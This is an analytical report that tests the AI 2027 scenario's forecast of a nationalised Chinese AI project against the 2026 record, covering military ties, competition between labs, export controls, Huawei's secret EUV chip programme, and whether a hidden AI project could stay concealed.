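No frontier lab is publicly known to take research orders from the military. The PLA would be giving such orders if it decided which new capability a lab worked on or stopped the lab from working on something else, but not if it only used an existing model. A lab that won a military research contract would accept military direction of its research for one project, much as a lab accepts direction from the science ministry when it takes a ministry grant.

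A Chinese lab would probably find it harder than an American one to refuse military work. Anthropic publicly opposed some military uses of its models and went to court when the Pentagon retaliated. Triolo points out that Chinese policy leaves the final say over military AI to the state and gives private labs no right to refuse on moral grounds.

The PLA has less reason to give orders to AI labs that publish their model weights. It can download a leading Chinese model for free and pay a state contractor to adapt it, without needing the lab to help or to keep the work secret. It would need the lab for an unpublished model, or for a skill that has to be built in during training. Military demands on a lab are therefore most likely to concern closed models and unreleased research, where outsiders would be least likely to notice them.

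## The forecast of a single national AI project, compared with the record

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that China would begin to gather its AI research into one national project in mid-2026. It is a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, with footnotes and numerical forecasts. Millions of people have read it, including US Vice President JD Vance, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Luisa Rodriguez's interview with the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo.

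### What the scenario foresaw for China

The story follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. The authors invented DeepCent to avoid singling out DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba or another real company. By mid-2026 American chip controls have left China with about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. China's leader distrusts software companies and prefers to invest in manufacturing. But hawks in the Party warn him that he can't ignore the race to AGI any longer, and he "sets in motion the nationalization of Chinese AI research". Several things follow:

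- The state creates an "immediate information-sharing mechanism for AI companies". At first they share only ideas, but by the end of 2026 they also share trained models and divide tasks among their data centres.
- Over about a year, the best researchers merge into a "DeepCent-led collective" that pools its algorithms, data and computing power.
- The state creates a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. It has a giant data centre for DeepCent, along with secure housing and offices to which researchers eventually move.
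- Almost 50% of China's AI computing power works for the collective. More than 80% of new chips go to the zone, rising to over 90% by the end of the year.

In AI 2027, the zone has 40% of China's AI computing power by February 2027. The summary page puts it at 10% of the world's total, about as much as one leading American lab. These figures are hard to reconcile, because 40% of China's 12% share would be only about 5% of the world's total. For the zone to reach 10%, China's share would have to double within months.

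The scenario uses the word "nationalization", but it mostly describes centralisation. The labs lose control of their unpublished results, their computing power and eventually their research agendas, and much of that control goes to another company. The passage mentions no purchase of shares, so share registers would be a poor test of whether this forecast had come true.

In the same scenario, the American president considers nationalising OpenBrain but decides against it because his advisers say it would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". Triolo thinks Beijing reasons in much the same way. The fictional Chinese leader has a stronger motive than the president to pool the labs because he is behind. Several labs that each have a small share of a small national total can't match OpenBrain individually, but together they might come close.

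On their website, Kokotajlo and colleagues call the scenario a best guess that depicts "one of many possible futures", and say it is not a recommendation. One of them, Eli Lifland, said in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they tried to choose the most likely outcome on high-level matters such as government involvement, then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. Whether the state pools the labs at all is therefore a much fairer test of the forecast than whether the data centre is at the predicted power plant.

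### The forecast against the record

The forecasters have not published a grade for the passage on China. Their own review, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), covers only the first year. Kokotajlo wrote in April 2026 that things seemed close to being on track (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*), but he was discussing how soon AI would automate programming.

| Element of the scenario | Record up to December 2026 | Reason |
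| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip controls leave China short of computing power | Documented | American export rules are public, and Chinese factories cannot fill the gap |
| China's best lab is about six months behind | Partly matched | The gap was about three months, counting only public models |
| The leadership commits fully to an AI push | Partly matched | Plans and funds exist, but they stress the use of AI more than AGI |
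| It decides to nationalise AI research | Not found | No known order; founders or technology firms still control the leading labs |
| Companies have to share their research | Not found | Known duties are to report to regulators, not to rivals |
| The best researchers merge around one lab | Not found | They still work for competing labs; the merger was not due until mid-2027 |
| The state tightens security around researchers | Reported | Unnamed sources describe travel permits, but no secure living quarters |
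| A central zone houses a giant data centre | Not found | The largest known sites are much smaller and have different owners |
| Almost half of China's computing power serves one collective | Not found | No known operator or group has such a share |
| Over 80% of new chips go to the zone | Not found | Several companies still buy chips for themselves |

The scenario was most accurate about China's circumstances and least accurate about how the leadership would respond to them. It predicted a shortage of chips, and a small gap between the best Chinese and American models, more than a year in advance. But both were already visible in April 2025, so they were easier to predict than a change of policy.

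FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed to the scenario's timeline forecasts, found a similar pattern in April 2026 when it checked the scenario against events. Its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) lists many parallels in the United States, including the Pentagon's contracts with AI labs and the government's clash with Anthropic. It notes that China was conspicuously absent, or that its activity was not publicly known, and takes this as evidence against China having a major role in what happens next.

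Bettors on Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, a play-money market, were also sceptical. In an undated copy of the page, they gave a 9% chance that the Party would nationalise AI research, compared with 28% to 70% for the other predictions. A small market like this is weak evidence, but it suggests that even people who followed the scenario closely did not expect this part to come true on time.

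The forecast may simply be early. AI Futures Project calculated that measurable AI progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario, published in April 2025, put the Chinese decision about 15 months later. At 65% of that pace, the decision would come after about 23 months, around March 2027. This adjustment makes sense only if China's leaders react to what AI can do, as they do in the scenario, and it does not apply if they never wanted a single project.

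Anthropic's Mythos model reportedly alarmed Chinese officials in 2026, much as OpenBrain's progress alarms the Party hawks in the scenario. The officials responded with the summer meetings on foreign access to Chinese models, and their alarm led to export controls rather than a merger of the labs. Neither The Straits Times nor any other known account mentions talk of pooling the labs' researchers or chips. This single episode is only a partial test of how officials react, and a bigger shock might produce a different response.

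### Price wars and poaching

The labs have spent the past two years taking customers and staff from one another. Lin (2026) argues in *Forged in a Knife Fight* that market forces have driven China's rise in AI as much as the state has. He uses the Chinese word *neijuan*, or involution, for competition so intense that it wears down everyone involved.

In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99%, which made it almost free for businesses. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut their own prices within days. Two years later DeepSeek announced a permanent 75% cut for V4-Pro, and Lin expected competitors to retaliate. Low prices help the government's aim of spreading AI through the economy, so officials may be happy with a price war. But it also costs the labs money they could spend on chips. An authority trying to build the strongest possible model with scarce resources would have good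 reason to stop the price war.

The labs also compete for researchers. ByteDance, Tencent and others have offered millions to rivals' staff, and changing employers is easy because the whole frontier industry is within a two-hour flight. Lin considers it wasteful for companies to take trained people from each other instead of training new ones. But researchers who move also spread knowledge of what worked and what failed, which is part of what the scenario's sharing mechanism was supposed to achieve. Here, though, the researcher and the new employer decide on the move, and the former employer has not agreed to share the knowledge.

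Provinces add to the rivalry by financing competing companies, sometimes from outside their own territory. Lin counts more than 30 provincial governments doing this. Anhui's AI plan cites competition with other regions as the reason for its investments, not national security or instructions from Beijing. The provinces are spending a lot of state money, but on the duplicated work that a national project would be meant to end.

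New competitors are still arriving. Osawa describes three, which appear to be the phone maker Xiaomi, the food delivery company Meituan and the games studio miHoYo. He likens their entry to Apple, DoorDash and Epic Games all deciding to train language models from scratch.

This competition does not rule out state involvement. Lin thinks Beijing's policies helped to cause each kind of competition, even though Beijing cannot fully control any of them. Yu's phrase "managed pluralism" describes the same mixture. A government can also let companies compete for customers while they cooperate on a secret project. But the competition is hard to reconcile with the later stages of the forecast, in which the best researchers work for the same employer and most new chips go to one place.

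Another objection is that Beijing may not be trying to win the race that the forecast describes. *China is running multiple AI races*, a March 2026 Brookings essay by the China scholar Kyle Chan, argues that Chinese developers are competing on more than the power of their largest model. According to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's research site, they are also competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products. A month later, in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026), he told a committee of the US Congress that Chinese policymakers aimed to use AI as a tool, not to achieve AGI.

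If Chan is right, the leadership lacks the motive that drives the scenario, which is to reach AGI first. A single giant project makes sense for that goal, but it would do little to get AI into factories and hospitals, where many companies adapting cheap models to local needs would probably do better. But Chan's claim is about intentions, and Johnson infers from some of the same plans that AGI has become a top priority. Even if the leadership cares mainly about adoption today, that could change quickly if an American lab automated its own research.

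### The case for an early stage

Some analysts see the controls of 2026 as the start of a larger change. Hsiao (2026), in *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls*, interpreted the summer talks as a sign that Beijing and Washington both increasingly regard the best models as strategic assets to control rather than goods to export freely. Hsiao did not forecast a merger of the labs, but the scenario's reasoning begins with a government that sees models this way.

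Taken together, the year's measures strengthen the case. According to press reports, officials now keep a list of important researchers and approve their trips. Much of the country's computing capacity is visible on a national platform, the Commerce Ministry learns of some models before their release, and a state fund has a vote at DeepSeek. A government that wanted to pool the labs would need to know who the best people were, where the chips were and what each lab was about to produce. Lin, who argues against the state-directed view, acknowledges that Beijing has the laws to compel companies and that the latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" on technological self-reliance. The scenario's project also starts small and grows over a year, so someone looking for its early months could reasonably point to 2026.

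But a government that only wanted to keep people and technology from leaving the country would take nearly all the same measures. Hsiao notes that the limits under discussion would mirror recent US measures. The US government restricted foreign access to models without merging American labs.

A measure that was necessary for a joint project but did nothing to prevent leaks would be more informative. Officials might take chips from one lab and give them to another, order a lab to show its failed experiments to a rival, or assign researchers to a common institute. There is no known case of any of these. The promise of automatic licences for open-weight releases is some evidence against a joint project, because each release gives a lab's work to foreign competitors. In the scenario, the Chinese project cuts its data centre off from outside networks. A leadership preparing for that would probably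 have stopped open releases first.

The controls would make a national project easier to start. If Beijing decided on one in 2027, it would already have much of the information it needed and could act faster than in 2024. This is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it is only weak evidence that the project has begun.

### The secret chip-making project

China appears to have run a centralised, secret technology programme in recent years, but for making chips rather than AI models. In December 2025, Reuters reported that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. Chipmakers use these machines to print the smallest circuits on advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only one that sells them. People involved compared the effort to the Manhattan Project.

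According to the story carried by Daily Sabah, the programme was part of a six-year government drive for self-sufficiency in chips. State media had named Ding Xuexiang, the head of the Party's science commission, as being in charge of the chip strategy, but the Shenzhen project was secret. Huawei coordinated a nationwide network of companies and state research institutes, involving thousands of engineers.

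TechRepublic's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’* reports that engineers worked under false names inside a guarded compound. A person familiar with the recruitment said the project was classified and that nobody outside was to know what the staff were building or who they were. Ground News' *How China built its ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival the West* adds that former ASML engineers built the machine, and that about 100 recent graduates worked on copying parts, using components salvaged from old equipment.

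The prototype fills almost a whole factory floor. When Reuters published its story, the machine could generate the right kind of light but had not yet produced working chips. Asia Times reported that the government wanted chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

All these accounts repeat one Reuters investigation based on unnamed sources, and the Chinese authorities did not respond to Reuters' questions. If the investigation is accurate, the project is a good example of centralisation without nationalisation, because Huawei could direct the work of many organisations without the state first buying Huawei.

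| Feature | Chip-making project, as Reuters reported it | Frontier AI labs by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinator | Huawei | None known |
| Link to the top leadership | Ding Xuexiang, whom state media named as head of the wider strategy | Ding's commission probably has some role, but its decisions on AI are unknown |
| Workplace | A guarded compound, with false names | Separate company offices |
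| Goal | One working machine | Many competing models |
| Results | Kept secret | Often published for anyone to download |

### Could an AI project stay hidden?

The chip project shows that China can keep a large programme secret for a while. Engineers finished the prototype in early 2025, but the public didn't learn of it until that December. Even ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, who was as well placed to judge as almost anyone outside China, had said earlier in the year that China would need "many, many years" to get that far, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. An AI programme that began in mid-2026 would be about six months old that December, so the lack of press reports is weak evidence against one.

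A larger AI project would be harder to hide. The zone in *AI 2027* has two gigawatts of power and the equivalent of two million H100 chips by February 2027, about 25 times the estimated capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger. A site that large would be very hard to hide from satellites. Other companies would also notice if four-fifths of all new chips stopped reaching the market. The full project described in the scenario would almost certainly have left traces by now.

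Kokotajlo makes a related argument in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, where he explains how America and China could verify an agreement to slow AI development. He says that about 99% of the world's AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare to one another, and that a covert project running on smuggled chips could not keep pace with open projects. But this verification would rely on monitoring that does not exist today. Without it, a satellite image can show that a data centre is running but not what it is training. A secret project that could use part of a known site would not have to hide a building.

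A hidden project the size of one private lab is therefore possible. Cunningham estimates that a site like Horinger has more than enough capacity to develop a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3. The state could staff the project partly with recent graduates, whom few outsiders would miss, as it reportedly did for the project in Shenzhen. But this would add a secret competitor without merging the existing labs. To match the forecast, the project would have to take in well-known researchers from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Rival labs are already trying to hire these researchers and would soon notice that they had gone.

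The first stage of the scenario, in which the companies share ideas, would be the easiest to hide. It would need no new building and might consist of a monthly meeting between a few research directors. The companies in the story are still finishing their own work at that stage, so outsiders would continue to see rival labs releasing separate models. Published papers and poached staff would already explain any similarities in their designs. Price wars and competing releases are good evidence against a merger, but they cannot rule out private meetings. Zhipu and MiniMax would probably have to tell their shareholders if the state ordered them to hand over valuable research, but a secrecy order might prevent them from doing so.

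Censorship could indirectly indicate whether China's leadership has come to see AGI as a matter of national security. If it had, *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, an analysis from April 2025, would expect censors to block foreign forecasts more consistently, control domestic discussion more tightly and promote an official account of China's AI ambitions. The analysis found that the *AI 2027* website was still accessible in China after the scenario came out, even though it describes a coup against the Communist Party. It did not treat this as proof of indifference, because Chinese censors concentrate on material that might mobilise large numbers of people, and few in China were reading about the scenario. The check would be worth repeating now that the date *AI 2027* gave for China's awakening has passed.

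Later stages would be harder to conceal because outsiders would see fewer separate models. In the scenario, Chinese companies are sharing trained models and splitting up tasks by the end of 2026, with one data centre training a new model while others produce data for it or run experiments.
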